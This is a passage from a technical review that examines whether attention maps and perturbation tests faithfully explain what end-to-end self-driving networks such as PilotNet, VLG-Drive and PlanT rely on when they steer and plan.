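With PilotNet's filters, the feature vector at one grid position depends on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, about three-quarters as tall as Kim and Canny's image. The attention map, however, shows that position's weight over only 8 by 8 pixels before smoothing. A bright spot on bare road may therefore get its weight from a sign 25 pixels away, although the pixels in the middle of the larger patch usually affect the feature vector most.

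An attention weight does not reflect the size of the feature it multiplies. Position A, with a weight of 0.6 and a feature value of 0.1, passes 0.06 to the next layer, while position B, with a weight of 0.1 and a feature value of 3, passes on 0.3. A would be six times as bright as B on the attention map, even though it passes on a fifth as much.

Some differences between attention maps may have no effect on steering. In a design that adds up 200 weighted vectors of 64 numbers each, the sum has only 64 numbers, so many different sets of 200 weights produce exactly the same sum and the same steering. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for language models, mentions two corrections to attention weights. One accounts for the size of the vectors, and the other removes the part of the weights that can't affect the result.

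Later layers can reverse the effect of an attended feature as well as discard it. Suppose the left and right lane lines have equal attention weights, and the output layer multiplies the left feature by 1 and the right one by −1. The two lines are then equally bright on the attention map but push the steering in opposite directions.

Information can also bypass the attention weights, as in Kim and Canny's network, where the hidden state goes straight to the output layer. If β, which scales the attended features, is close to 0, the steering comes almost entirely from the memory of earlier frames. The attention map would look just as bright, because its weights still sum to 1 and it doesn't show β.

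Dark areas are somewhat better evidence, since a weight of exactly zero would remove a position's features. But softmax never gives exactly zero, and a cue in a dark area can still act through the features of neighbouring positions. It can also affect the other weights, because its score is in the softmax denominator. Kim and Canny masked each bright patch in turn and found that more than half were spurious.

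### The dispute over attention as explanation

The general argument began in research on language. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify texts, answer questions or compare sentences. Most tests used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's features also contain information about the words around it. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

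In their first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradients had a τ of about 0.44 on film reviews. On a task of separating hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. These values rose to between 0.67 and 0.79 when they replaced the recurrent part of the network with one that processes each word separately. The low agreement is therefore probably due in large part to the recurrent part mixing information from neighbouring words. A driving network's convolutional layers also mix information from neighbouring parts of the image.

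For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the trained attention weights at random, and then searched for the most different set of weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weight lay mainly on "waste". A set that favoured "was" gave the same output, a 1 percent probability that the review was positive. They often found such alternatives. An exception was patients whom the network classed as diabetic from their hospital notes, for whom moving the weights did change the output, perhaps because a few words are decisive.

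Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second test. A trained component computes the weights from the text, and Jain and Wallace bypassed that component when they shuffled the weights or searched for new ones separately for each review. The average review has 179 words and the output is one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation among several, so the existence of alternatives doesn't refute it.

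In their own version of the test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. The result was less dramatic than in the original test, but on film reviews the second network classified as accurately as the first with clearly different weights. They then put fixed attention weights into a simple model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ. So the original weights contain information about which words matter, even though another network can reach the same predictions without them.

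They also suggested checking whether the network needs attention at all. On two sets of news texts, fixing all the weights at the same value hardly lowered the scores, and they dropped those sets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Kim and Canny's table can be used for a rough version of this check, because their recurrent network without attention treats all 200 positions alike. Attention reduced the error from 1.57 to about 1.2 degrees on the HCE recordings but made no difference on the Udacity recordings, so the Udacity maps come from a component the network did not need.

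Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should caution anyone who expects the weights to provide one true, faithful account. Developers looking for a fault and investigators studying a crash need a faithful explanation, so for them the objections of Jain and Wallace largely stand. But Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not ground truth either, and that the trained network might never produce the alternative weights they found.

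Later work didn't settle the matter. A 2022 overview, summarised in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), concluded that the usefulness of attention depends heavily on the task. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites an experiment in which researchers deleted words until the decision flipped, and found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient predicted the important words better than the weight alone. Others asked why anyone should use attention when saliency methods already exist. In a car, one reason is that attention maps are fast to compute, though VisualBackProp is fast too.

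Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, extended the dispute to driving, using a planner that works on lists of objects. They describe an attention weight as a measure of how strongly information from an object flows into the output's representation, not how much the object affects the output. They tested this distinction by removing objects one at a time.

### Designs meant to give clearer maps

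At Waymo, Kim and Bansal (2020) tried to make attention maps sharper in *Attentional Bottleneck*. They worked with ChauffeurNet, a network that takes a drawn top-down view of the scene instead of camera images and outputs the car's next ten positions. Separate layers of the drawing show the lanes, traffic lights, planned route and surrounding road users. Adding an ordinary attention layer produced "vague and verbose" maps that highlighted every potentially important object. It also made the planned paths less accurate, in contrast to Kim and Canny's steering results.

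They limited how much attended information could reach the planner. The network weights the features of the whole scene as before, then averages them into a single vector, z. Because z can hold little information, training favours the few things that matter most. Lane layout and similar context would take up too much of z, so a second branch passes that information to the planner in full. The attention maps became much sparser, and the paths were slightly more accurate than those of the original network. Training and testing used about 60 days of driving.

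The second branch has no attention weights on the map, so the road layout can influence the path without being highlighted. Kim and Bansal make a similar criticism of an earlier design, which fed the whole scene to the planner alongside the attended objects. Their own bypass is smaller because it leaves out the other road users and the traffic lights.

To measure how sparse a map is, they used entropy:

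$$S(\alpha)=-\sum_i \alpha_i\log\alpha_i$$

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when all the weight is on one position and about 7.8 nats when it is spread evenly over the map's 2,500 positions. A map with low entropy is easier to read, but the entropy would be just as low if the network concentrated its weight on the wrong car.

The cases in which Kim and Bansal changed the scene are more relevant. When they removed the vehicles ahead, the attention moved to a stop sign. When they turned a red light green, it moved from the light to the vehicles ahead. These shifts are sensible, and the attention evidently depends on more than fixed positions in the image. A test of faithfulness would also have to compare the planned paths. In other examples, the map left out the oncoming lanes at a junction. Kim and Bansal note that either the network had neglected those lanes or the map had failed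 to show that it used them, and the omission alone isn't enough to tell which.

The attention maps also depend on the network's other tasks. ChauffeurNet can learn to predict other road users' movements as a side task, which helps it plan. Because this prediction requires attention to all road users, a map shared by both tasks would no longer single out those that matter to the car's own path. Kim and Bansal therefore gave the prediction task its own attention branch.

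The network in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) divides the camera image into 48 fixed, overlapping boxes of four shapes, computes one attention weight per box and steers from the weighted sum of the boxes' features. It has a separate attention layer for each of the commands follow the lane, go straight, turn left and turn right. Even the smallest box covers half the image's height and a quarter of its width, so the attention map can't isolate a single traffic light or a distant pedestrian.

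This network drove in the CARLA simulator at about 10 kilometres an hour and completed 84 percent of the test drives, compared with 69 percent for a version without attention. Kim and Canny had no such closed-loop evidence. However, the version without attention also used the whole image instead of the boxes, so part of the gain may come from the boxes.

For the turn commands, attention falls mostly on the side the car is about to turn to. Cultrera and colleagues interpret this as the network finding the junction, and report that the attended area widens when no junction is in sight. When they changed the attention layer to score each box separately, without information about its position, success on drives with one turn fell from 97 to 47 percent. A weighted sum does not preserve position, so the network probably also uses the choice of boxes to keep track of left and right. A bright box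 on the right may then partly encode its position, whatever it contains.

Removing the 32 smallest boxes lowered performance by only 2.5 percentage points on average. Cultrera and colleagues kept them partly because the attention maps would be much coarser without them.

### Attention over image patches

Most 2026 planners are transformers, with many attention layers instead of one. The network cuts each camera image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Other tokens stand for parts of the plan, such as the car's position two seconds ahead. In an attention layer, each token produces three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that one token gives to another depends on how well its query matches the other's key:

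$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad z=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

Here d is the length of the key. The layer adds the result z to the token's previous content. In self-attention, the patches take information from one another, while in cross-attention, the plan tokens take information from the patches.

Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. A published picture has to combine these weights, usually by averaging them, which can hide the head that determines what the car does. Suppose one of 12 heads puts a weight of 0.9 on a pedestrian, the other 11 put 0.01 there, and all 12 put 0.1 on the road ahead. The average is 0.08 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the road, so the road looks brighter in the picture even if the first head alone makes the car brake.

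Self-attention also mixes information across the image more widely than a convolutional network does. After a few layers, the token for a patch of road can contain information about a traffic light on the other side of the image. Attention rollout is meant to trace this mixing by multiplying the weights of successive layers, with a correction for the content each token keeps from the layer before. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez include it among the methods they test. Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out the size of the values and the other calculations between the attention layers.

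*Latent-WAM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses attention maps to support claims about what its planner has learned. An encoder compresses each image from three cameras into 16 scene tokens, and a decoder turns these into a path for the next four seconds. During training, the encoder also learns to reproduce the features of a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. The maps show which image patches the scene tokens draw on. With the extra training, the bright areas lie on lane markings and drivable road; without it, they spread over the background. Wang and colleagues conclude that the encoder focuses on what matters for planning and that its attention follows the intended driving direction.

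The training raised the planner's score on the driving benchmark NAVSIM v2 from 88.3 to 89.3, so the version with scattered attention was only one point worse. Either the background contains useful information, or the weight on it does little harm. The pictures also don't show the decoder's own attention weights, which determine how much each scene token contributes to the path. A scene token may therefore gather information about lane markings that the decoder hardly uses.

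Another problem with the claim about driving direction is that, as the paper describes the network, the encoder receives only the images, and the driving command joins the scene tokens afterwards. The same images would therefore produce the same attention map whether the command was to turn left or go straight. The match between attention and direction must come from the images, for instance because the car is already in a turning lane or has started to turn.

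Other planners use similar pictures. *MOJITO* (2026) averages the attention of eight future positions of the car and presents the change in pattern from layer to layer as validation that the planner adapts to the driving context. Averaging can also hide attention to a pedestrian who affects only the nearest positions. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) calculates how much of the averaged attention falls on traffic-critical objects, which makes comparisons between networks less dependent on chosen examples. However, this measures plausibility, since the score rises when attention falls on objects that people consider important.

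The caption to the attention pictures in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) is more careful, describing them as "spatial reading patterns rather than causal contributions". *VLG-Drive* (2026) measures such a pattern over many scenes. The strip of road along the car's reference path makes up 2.19 percent of the planner's main feature grid but receives 12.89 percent of the attention there. When the command is to go straight, 59.5 percent of the attention goes to the front camera, and when there is no known command, the three cameras get roughly equal shares. Most of the attention still falls outside the strip, so these figures alone can't establish which part the plan depends on. *VLG-Drive* therefore replaces selected features with the average for the same camera, recomputes the path, and finds that the plan depends on a small set of cells concentrated along it.

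## Experiments that move, mask or replace the marked parts of the image

If a heat map is faithful, changing the parts of the image it highlights should change the driving, and changing the other parts should make little difference. Since 2017, researchers have tested this on driving networks by sliding pixels sideways, blacking out patches, overwriting features inside the network and generating altered street photographs.

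### Sliding the marked pixels

Bojarski and colleagues split each of PilotNet's input images into a marked part and a background. The marked part contained every pixel where the VisualBackProp map exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin around those areas. They then shifted only the marked part, only the background, or the whole image sideways, gave the altered image to PilotNet and recorded the change in 1/r.

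Over a sample of 200 images, the median change in 1/r grew linearly with the distance the marked pixels moved. It was nearly as large as the change from shifting the whole image and much larger than the change from shifting only the background. Shifting is a good test for a steering network because an image shifted sideways looks roughly like the view from a car that has turned slightly. NVIDIA's team had trained PilotNet on such views, paired with corrected steering, so the response to shifting the whole image is a reasonable baseline.

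The 30-pixel margin makes the result weaker than it looks. The team added it because positions in the deeper layers draw on wide patches of the input. The margin fits PilotNet's fifth layer, where each position draws on a patch 61 pixels square, or 30 pixels on either side of the centre. But PilotNet's input is only 66 pixels high and 200 wide. If the margin applies to that image, as the paper's wording implies, one bright pixel halfway up becomes a block that covers most of the height and almost a third of the width. Four such pixels spread across the image would put nearly all of it in the marked part, and a pair of lane lines could easily do the same. Sliding the marked part would then slide nearly the whole image, regardless of where the map's bright spots were.

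The paper reports no control test in which the team slid a randomly placed area as large as the marked part and compared the steering. Such a test would have shown whether the location of the marks mattered or only their size. The team chose the margin empirically, but the paper gives no results for other margins, so a reader can't tell whether a margin of 10 pixels would have left the background with a much bigger effect on the steering.

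The medians don't show how much the background affected individual frames. The background could have had a large effect in as many as 99 of the 200 images without moving the median much. If sliding the background shifted the steering left in some frames and right in others, the median could even be close to zero when every change was large. A median is therefore little help to an investigator who wants to know why a car left its lane in one particular frame.

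This kind of test would also miss some cues. A stop line, a clear sky or plain asphalt looks almost the same when moved sideways, so the steering would barely change even if the network relied on it. And because the team moved all the marked regions together, they would not have noticed a spurious one as long as the others controlled the steering.

Sliding only one part of an image also creates artifacts. Lane lines break at the border between the two parts, and the strip that the moved pixels leave behind has to be filled. PilotNet never trained on images with these artifacts, so some of its response to either kind of slide may be a response to them. They could explain part of the small background effect, but so could missed cues, and the experiment can't separate the two.

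The test supports the modest conclusion that, on typical frames, the widened regions contain most of what determines PilotNet's steering. NVIDIA's captions contain stronger claims. In their 2020 report, Bojarski and colleagues describe one picture as showing PilotNet "guided by" a front loader on the right and the kerb on the left. To establish that, they would have had to move the front loader by itself.

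### Kim and Canny's causal filter

Kim and Canny tested the bright patches separately and expected many of them to be irrelevant. Trees and bushes often stand where road signs might be, so the attention layer must let the foliage through for the network to rule out a sign, even though the foliage usually has no effect on the steering.

Their filter starts from the attention map, enlarged to the size of the image and smoothed. It draws 500 random points over the map, more densely where the map is brighter, and combines the points from consecutive frames, using time as a third dimension. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones as noise. Each group is a blob, and its outline in a given frame is the convex hull of its points, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. The filter sets every pixel inside the outline to zero,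 runs the network again and measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes. It keeps only the blobs that make a difference on the map.

In the Comma.ai recordings, 62 percent of the blobs were spurious, and in the HCE recordings 58 percent were. The paper gives no figure for Udacity. In both the Comma.ai and HCE recordings, then, most of the bright blobs in the unfiltered maps did not affect the steering.

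The filtered map can contain only blobs that were already on the attention map, so the filter removes spurious regions but can't find missed cues. A region that receives 1 percent of the attention gets about five of the 500 points, and DBSCAN may discard those as noise before the filter tests them. A region with a tenth of that attention will often get no points. Yang and colleagues, who study multi-camera planners, take their candidate regions from every part of every camera image, so they can in principle find a cue that an attention map doesn't highlight.

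Kim and Canny's filter also measures a loss of accuracy rather than a change in the output. Suppose the human driver steered 5 degrees to the right and the network predicted 3. If the network predicts 7 with a blob blacked out, its output has changed by 4 degrees but its error is still 2 degrees, so the filter would classify the blob as spurious. If it predicted 5 instead, the error would vanish, and the filter would again detect no loss of accuracy. Such cases could easily have occurred on the Comma.ai test recordings, where the network was off by about 2.5 degrees on average.

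The filter is especially likely to miss shortcuts. A shortcut that misleads the network on new roads makes its predictions worse, so blacking it out can improve them, and the filter would then remove from the map the region that a developer most needs to find. Similarly, in image classification, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) blacked out the image regions that contributed most to shortcuts, and accuracy often stayed the same or improved. Kim and Canny could have avoided the problem by comparing the two predictions with each other instead of comparing each with the human's steering.

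Because the filter tests one blob at a time, it may also delete both of two redundant cues, such as left and right lane lines that could each keep the car centred on their own. Redundant cues and the accuracy measure both tend to inflate the share of spurious blobs, so the true shares may be lower than 62 and 58 percent. The share also depends on how large an effect must be to count, and the paper doesn't state a threshold.

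The paper's introduction describes a slightly different operation, in which the filter sets a blob's attention weights to zero. That would remove the features at those grid positions but leave the same pixels' influence on neighbouring features. Blacking out the pixels removes their influence everywhere, but it also makes the network compute new attention weights for the rest of the image. Kim and Canny also consider masking the features directly, which would take less computation because the convolutional layers would run only once. They point out that the features' low resolution would make it hard to separate one object from another, such as a car from a lane marking.

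### Overwriting features in a 2026 planner

*VLG-Drive* uses this feature-level approach and adds the control regions that the PilotNet test lacked. The planner divides the images from its three cameras into 1,530 cells of 64 by 64 pixels. A three-layer decoder attends to the cells' features and produces eight waypoints for the next four seconds. In every decoder layer, the team replaced the features of selected cells with the average feature from the same camera, then measured how far the waypoints moved. They did this for the 5 percent of cells with the most attention (about 77 cells), the 5 percent with the least, and three random sets of the same size. They also replaced the features of the cells along the car's reference path and, as a control, those of an equal number of random cells.

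| Overwritten cells | Average shift of the waypoints |
|---|---|
| 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| Random 5% | 0.066 m |
| 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |
| Strip along the reference path | 0.414 m |
| Random cells, as many as in the strip | 0.043 m |

Overwriting the most attended cells moved the path about eleven times as far as overwriting random ones. The two groups are the same size, so the difference can't come from the amount of information removed. This is good evidence that this planner's attention weights reflect which cells the path depends on.

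The tiny shift for the least attended cells is less informative. A cell's feature reaches the waypoints only after the decoder multiplies it by the cell's attention weight, so a cell with a weight near zero can hardly affect them. The result for the most attended cells was harder to predict, since a heavily weighted feature may contain nothing that the later calculations use.

A cell on the road ahead may also carry information about other parts of the picture or about how fast the car has been going. The features come from two large pretrained models, one for vision and language and one for three-dimensional geometry. The vision-language model mixes information across the images, and its written prompt contains the route command and the car's recent motion. The team is careful to conclude only that the predictions depend on a small set of "localized memory cells". But a viewer who sees those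 cells drawn over the photograph could easily conclude that the planner relies on the asphalt. To test that, the team would have to change the asphalt in the image and run the pretrained models again.

The experiment used 12 scenes, one for each combination of four route commands (left, straight, right and unknown) and three levels of path error. The scenes cover a good range of situations, but the reported figures are averages, so the attention weights could still be misleading in one or two scenes. The experiment also overwrote 77 cells at once, so it can't show whether each cell matters.

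### Steady attention on the sky

A planner from the carmaker Xiaomi shows the opposite case, in which a region gets a lot of attention but matters very little. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) describes the planner, a transformer that predicts the car's accelerations over the next few seconds as 40 tokens. Averaged over its 18 layers, 16 attention heads and all 40 tokens, the attention falls on roads, lane markings, vehicles and signs, but also consistently on the sky, most of all in the front camera's image. The same pattern appears in the first, seventh, thirteenth and last layers.

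Xiaomi's team suspects that the sky acts as an attention sink. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when little in the image is relevant to the token, its attention has to go somewhere, and smooth patches that look much the same in every frame are a convenient place for it. The team also considers that the network may use the sky patches to store general information about the scene, such as the weather or the brightness.

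To test this, the team masked the top third of the front camera's image, a rough stand-in for the sky. The average error of the planned path rose by 2 millimetres, from 0.770 to 0.772 metres. On this measure, the bright sky is a spurious region. Masking it also made the attention map look more sensible, with more weight on road boundaries, lane markings, vehicles and signs, even though the planned path was slightly worse.

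The team then did the reverse and kept only the top third, which hid the road, the lane markings and most of the traffic from the front camera. The average error was only one centimetre, or 1.3 percent, higher than with the full image, at 0.780 metres. The team concludes from this test that the lower part of the image is essential for accurate planning, but the front image mattered surprisingly little, including the parts that the attention map marked for good reasons.

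This could have several causes. The planner also receives side images, earlier observations, a navigation command and the car's own state, which may be enough to predict ordinary driving. The measure is again the distance from the human driver's path, so a changed plan can score the same as the original. Averaging over many scenes also gives little weight to the rare ones where the front image is decisive, such as when a light has just turned red. Overhead traffic lights often appear in the top third of the image, so masking that part would hide them along with the sky. A better test would report how far each plan moved and list the scenes where it moved most.

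### Masked images unlike the training data

A network responds both to the loss of whatever was under a mask and to the mask itself. Kim and Canny's filter masks a blob by setting its hue, saturation and value to zero, which turns it into a black polygon with sharp edges, possibly in the middle of the lane. A steering network might treat this polygon as a dark car or a deep shadow. If the steering changes, the filter keeps the blob as a real cue, even though the original pixels may have been irrelevant. This error makes the share of spurious blobs look too small, whereas redundant cues and the accuracy measure make it look too large. Without further tests nobody can tell which bias is larger, so the figures of 62 and 58 percent are best taken to mean only that a large share of the blobs is spurious.

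Masking can strongly affect an image classifier's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) masked unimportant regions of medical images, and the classifier's predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) replaced parts of a bird photograph with random values from a Gaussian distribution. Replacing the bird lowered the classifier's probability from 0.44 to 0.19, but replacing the background lowered it to 0.16. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the background matters more than the bird.

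Masking random regions of the same size provides a control. Both the marked and random regions are affected by the mask, so any difference between the results is more likely to come from the content. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, masking the regions most relevant to the task reduced accuracy more than masking random regions for all but one combination of dataset and model. The control doesn't fully cancel the mask's effect, because a black polygon in the driving lane may disturb a steering network far more than one in the sky, and attention maps tend to mark the lane. Researchers could measure this disturbance by masking random patches in many frames and checking whether the steering shifts in one direction on average.

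One remedy is to use a replacement that fits the rest of the image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that zeros, averages and random noise can all produce inputs that never occur in training, and describes the alternative of drawing the replacement from values that are likely given the rest of the input. A patch of road, for example, would be filled with whatever usually appears between the surrounding pieces of road. The paper argues that the usual notion of an unnatural input fits internal features less well, because the network computes them all from the same image and they are closely tied together. Overwriting one of them, as *VLG-Drive* does, almost always creates a combination that no image would produce, so what matters is whether the new value only removes information or adds something misleading. An average feature probably misleads less than a row of zeros,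 but nobody has checked this for the planner.

Another remedy, available for transformers, is to leave some image patches out of the input, so that no black area appears. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), convolutional networks can't skip a missing region, because their filters slide over the whole image. Leaving patches out would suit most 2026 planners, though a planner that has always received complete images may still respond oddly to a gap.

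Developers can also train the network on masked images, so that the masked images used in later tests resemble its training data. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) proposes doing this by blacking out random pixels during training. But if engineers retrain PilotNet this way and then test its heat maps, the results describe the retrained network, which may rely on different cues from the one in the car. The method works best if developers train the final network this way from the start.

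### Realistic edits

Generating a new, realistic image avoids covering part of the original with a black polygon. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this for a classifier that decides from a street scene whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. It searches for the smallest change to the scene that would flip one of these four yes-or-no decisions.

They first train an image generator on the training portion of BDD100k, a dataset of 100,000 driving photographs. The generator builds a street scene from 40 "blobs", which roughly correspond to objects or parts of the road. Each blob has five spatial numbers φ for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a list of numbers ψ for its appearance. For a given photograph, the method finds the blob settings z^q with which the generator G best reproduces it, while keeping the classifier's internal features close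 to the original ones. It then adjusts the settings z to make the classifier M give the opposite answer y, with a penalty for every departure from the starting point:

$$\min_{z}\; L_{\mathrm{decision}}\big(M(G(z)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{40}\Big(\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^q\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^q\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first term is small when the classifier produces the desired output. The second sums the absolute changes over all the blobs, which favours solutions that alter few of them, and λ sets the weight of this term. A user can restrict the search to the appearance of objects, to their position or to a single car. An earlier method, *STEEX*, kept the scene layout fixed, so it could not test whether an object's position matters.

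The edits reveal things that a heat map can't. Both the distance to the car in front and its brake lights affected the classifier's decisions to move forward and to stop. In one scene, the car ahead appeared to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not choose to stop. It would have done so if the car had been closer and its lights brighter, or if the scene had included another vehicle with its brake lights on. Zemni and colleagues call the second result unexpected and worth investigating. A heat map over the original photograph could not have marked that other vehicle because it wasn't there. The absence of a solid line on the left similarly influenced the decision that a left turn was possible.

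The researchers also tested whether the edits help people understand a network. They deliberately trained a classifier with a fault, so that a car on either side of the road could affect its decision about turning right. Twenty participants studied example images with the classifier's decisions and the edited versions, and twenty others saw the same examples without the edits. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on new images. Those who had seen the edits were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for the others, which is barely better than guessing. When asked what they had learned about the classifier, 65 percent of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did.

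This is stronger evidence of usefulness than most work on driving heat maps offers, because the researchers knew about the fault in advance and could check whether people found it. Still, seven of the twenty people who saw the edits missed it. The study also compared showing the edits only with showing no explanation, so it can't show that the edits work better than a heat map.

Applying the method to end-to-end driving networks raises two problems. The classifier outputs yes or no, so there is always a decision to flip, whereas a steering network outputs a continuous value and the tester would have to choose how large a change to aim for. This seems manageable, since the group replaced the first term of the formula to extend the method to a network that outlines the drivable area. The harder problem is that the search can only change what the generator can draw. When it redraws the picture,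 the generator would probably remove the pixel-level traces of image warping that NVIDIA's newer networks had learned to steer by, along with their effect on the steering.

Realistic edits are also limited by what a heat map misses if the map is used to choose where to edit. *SAFE* (2023) uses saliency maps to guide its generator towards the most influential parts of a driving scene. This focuses the search but makes the method less likely to discover a cue that the saliency map missed, for much the same reason as Kim and Canny's filter.

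Realistic changes are much easier to make with planners that take a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. A tester can delete a car from the list without leaving a hole in an image, and can test every object in range, including those that received almost no attention, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did.

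## Checking attention against the removal of single road users

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) is a transformer planner that takes as input a short list of boxes representing vehicles and stretches of route, instead of an image, so each attention weight belongs to a whole vehicle or a stretch of route. Two studies of PlanT and its successor have since reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether attention identifies the road users that matter.

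### PlanT's list of boxes

Six numbers describe each vehicle: two for position and one each for orientation, width, length and speed. Two more boxes mark the next stretches of the planned route, each at most 10 metres long. The list covers vehicles within 30 metres, and in the main experiments it comes directly from the CARLA simulator, so it contains no detection errors.

PlanT turns every box into a token and adds a summary token that doesn't correspond to any box. The attention layers pass information from the other tokens to the summary token. A small recurrent network then converts the summary token into the car's next four positions.

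PlanT receives the state of the next traffic light as a red-or-green flag, which goes directly to the recurrent network after the attention layers. The light therefore has no attention weight, so a ranking by attention always misses this cue. When PlanT stops at a red light on an otherwise quiet road, the ranking still puts some vehicle first.

### The expert drives with one vehicle in view

Renz and colleagues scored each vehicle by adding up the weights that the summary token gave it in all layers and heads. To test the resulting ranking, they used the rule-based expert that PlanT had learned to imitate. This expert has access to the other vehicles' upcoming actions, uses them to predict where the vehicles will be, and brakes if it predicts a collision with even one of them.

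At every step of a drive, PlanT ranked the vehicles while the expert controlled the car. For collision avoidance, the expert could see only the top-ranked vehicle. Renz and colleagues divided the expert's driving score under this restriction by its score when it sees every vehicle, and called the result the relative filtered driving score.

*Supplementary Material for PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) defines the driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A drive that completes the route with two vehicle collisions therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

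When the expert reacted only to the vehicle chosen by PlanT's attention, it kept 96.82 percent of its unrestricted score. When it reacted only to the nearest vehicle, it kept 29.13 percent. The unrestricted expert scored about 77 points on the same benchmark, so limiting it to the vehicle chosen by attention lowered its score by roughly 2.4 points, about as much as its score varied between repeated runs.

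The nearest vehicle is a poor choice because it is often harmless. In one of the published scenes, two nearby vehicles are driving away at speed, and PlanT gives the most attention to a more distant one that the car would hit without braking. When merging, it attends to traffic coming from behind. But it sometimes gives the highest weight to a vehicle close behind the car and misses the one that matters.

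The comparison with PlanCNN is harder to interpret. PlanCNN is a convolutional network that receives the same information as PlanT, but in the form of a top-down drawing. It has no attention weights, so Renz and colleagues removed one vehicle at a time from the drawing and ranked the vehicles by how far each removal moved the planned positions. This ranking scored 82.83 percent, and they concluded that PlanT is more explainable than convolutional planners.

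But the comparison changes both the network and the ranking method. PlanCNN may be a weaker planner whose plans depend on vehicles that the expert can safely ignore. The removal ranking would then score badly even if it described those plans faithfully. Ranking PlanT's vehicles by removal as well would have separated the effect of the ranking method from that of the network.

The 96.82 percent also depends on the expert's driving, not PlanT's. Suppose PlanT gives its highest weight to the car ahead, but its later calculations discard that information and it slows down for another reason. The expert would still brake correctly for the car ahead, so the score would be high even though the attention map was unfaithful. Renz and colleagues consider this independence from the planner's own driving an advantage because it makes planners comparable. The code released with PlanT can also let PlanT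 itself drive with only its top-ranked vehicles in view, which would test the network more directly.

### Deleting each object from PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured the planner's own response. They used a newer version, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), which learned from a different rule-based expert, PDM-Lite. Its object list also includes pedestrians, construction obstacles, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, and extends up to 100 metres ahead. Three further tokens represent the road map, the route and the speed limit.

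PlanT 2.0 plans 20 path points, one metre apart, for steering. For speed, it plans eight future positions a quarter of a second apart, and the controller uses the distance between the third and fourth. If these lie 2 metres apart, the planned speed is 8 metres per second.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez generated more than 80,000 scenes in two CARLA towns, with a traffic simulator called SUMO moving the other road users. For each scene they ran the planner on the full list, deleted one object, ran it again, and repeated this for every object. They defined the relevance of object o as

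$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \mathrm{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \mathrm{m}}\right)$$

Here Δv is the change in planned speed, and ADE is the average distance between corresponding points of the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1.

Suppose the car plans to drive at 6 metres per second behind a slow van. With the van deleted, it plans to drive at 11 metres per second, and its path moves by 0.3 metres on average. The speed term is 5/2 = 2.5 and the path term is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. R is the larger of the two, 2.5, so the van is relevant. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the planner might overtake the van. Deleting the van might then change the speed by 0.4 metres per second and the path by 1.8 metres. R would be 1.2, so the van would still be relevant.

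PlanT 2.0 processes each position in its object list slightly differently, so shuffling the objects changes the plan even though the scene is the same. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set the divisors at their 99th percentile. Some allowance of this kind is necessary because deleting an object can also move the objects after it to new positions.

An object with R above 1 almost certainly affects the plan, but one with R below 1 may affect it too. If the car slows from 8 to 6.5 metres per second for a pedestrian, R is 0.75 and the pedestrian counts as irrelevant. The path term can also miss a late lane change. If the first 12 of the 20 path points do not move and the last eight shift sideways by a full lane of 3.5 metres, the average shift is 1.4 metres and R is 0.93.

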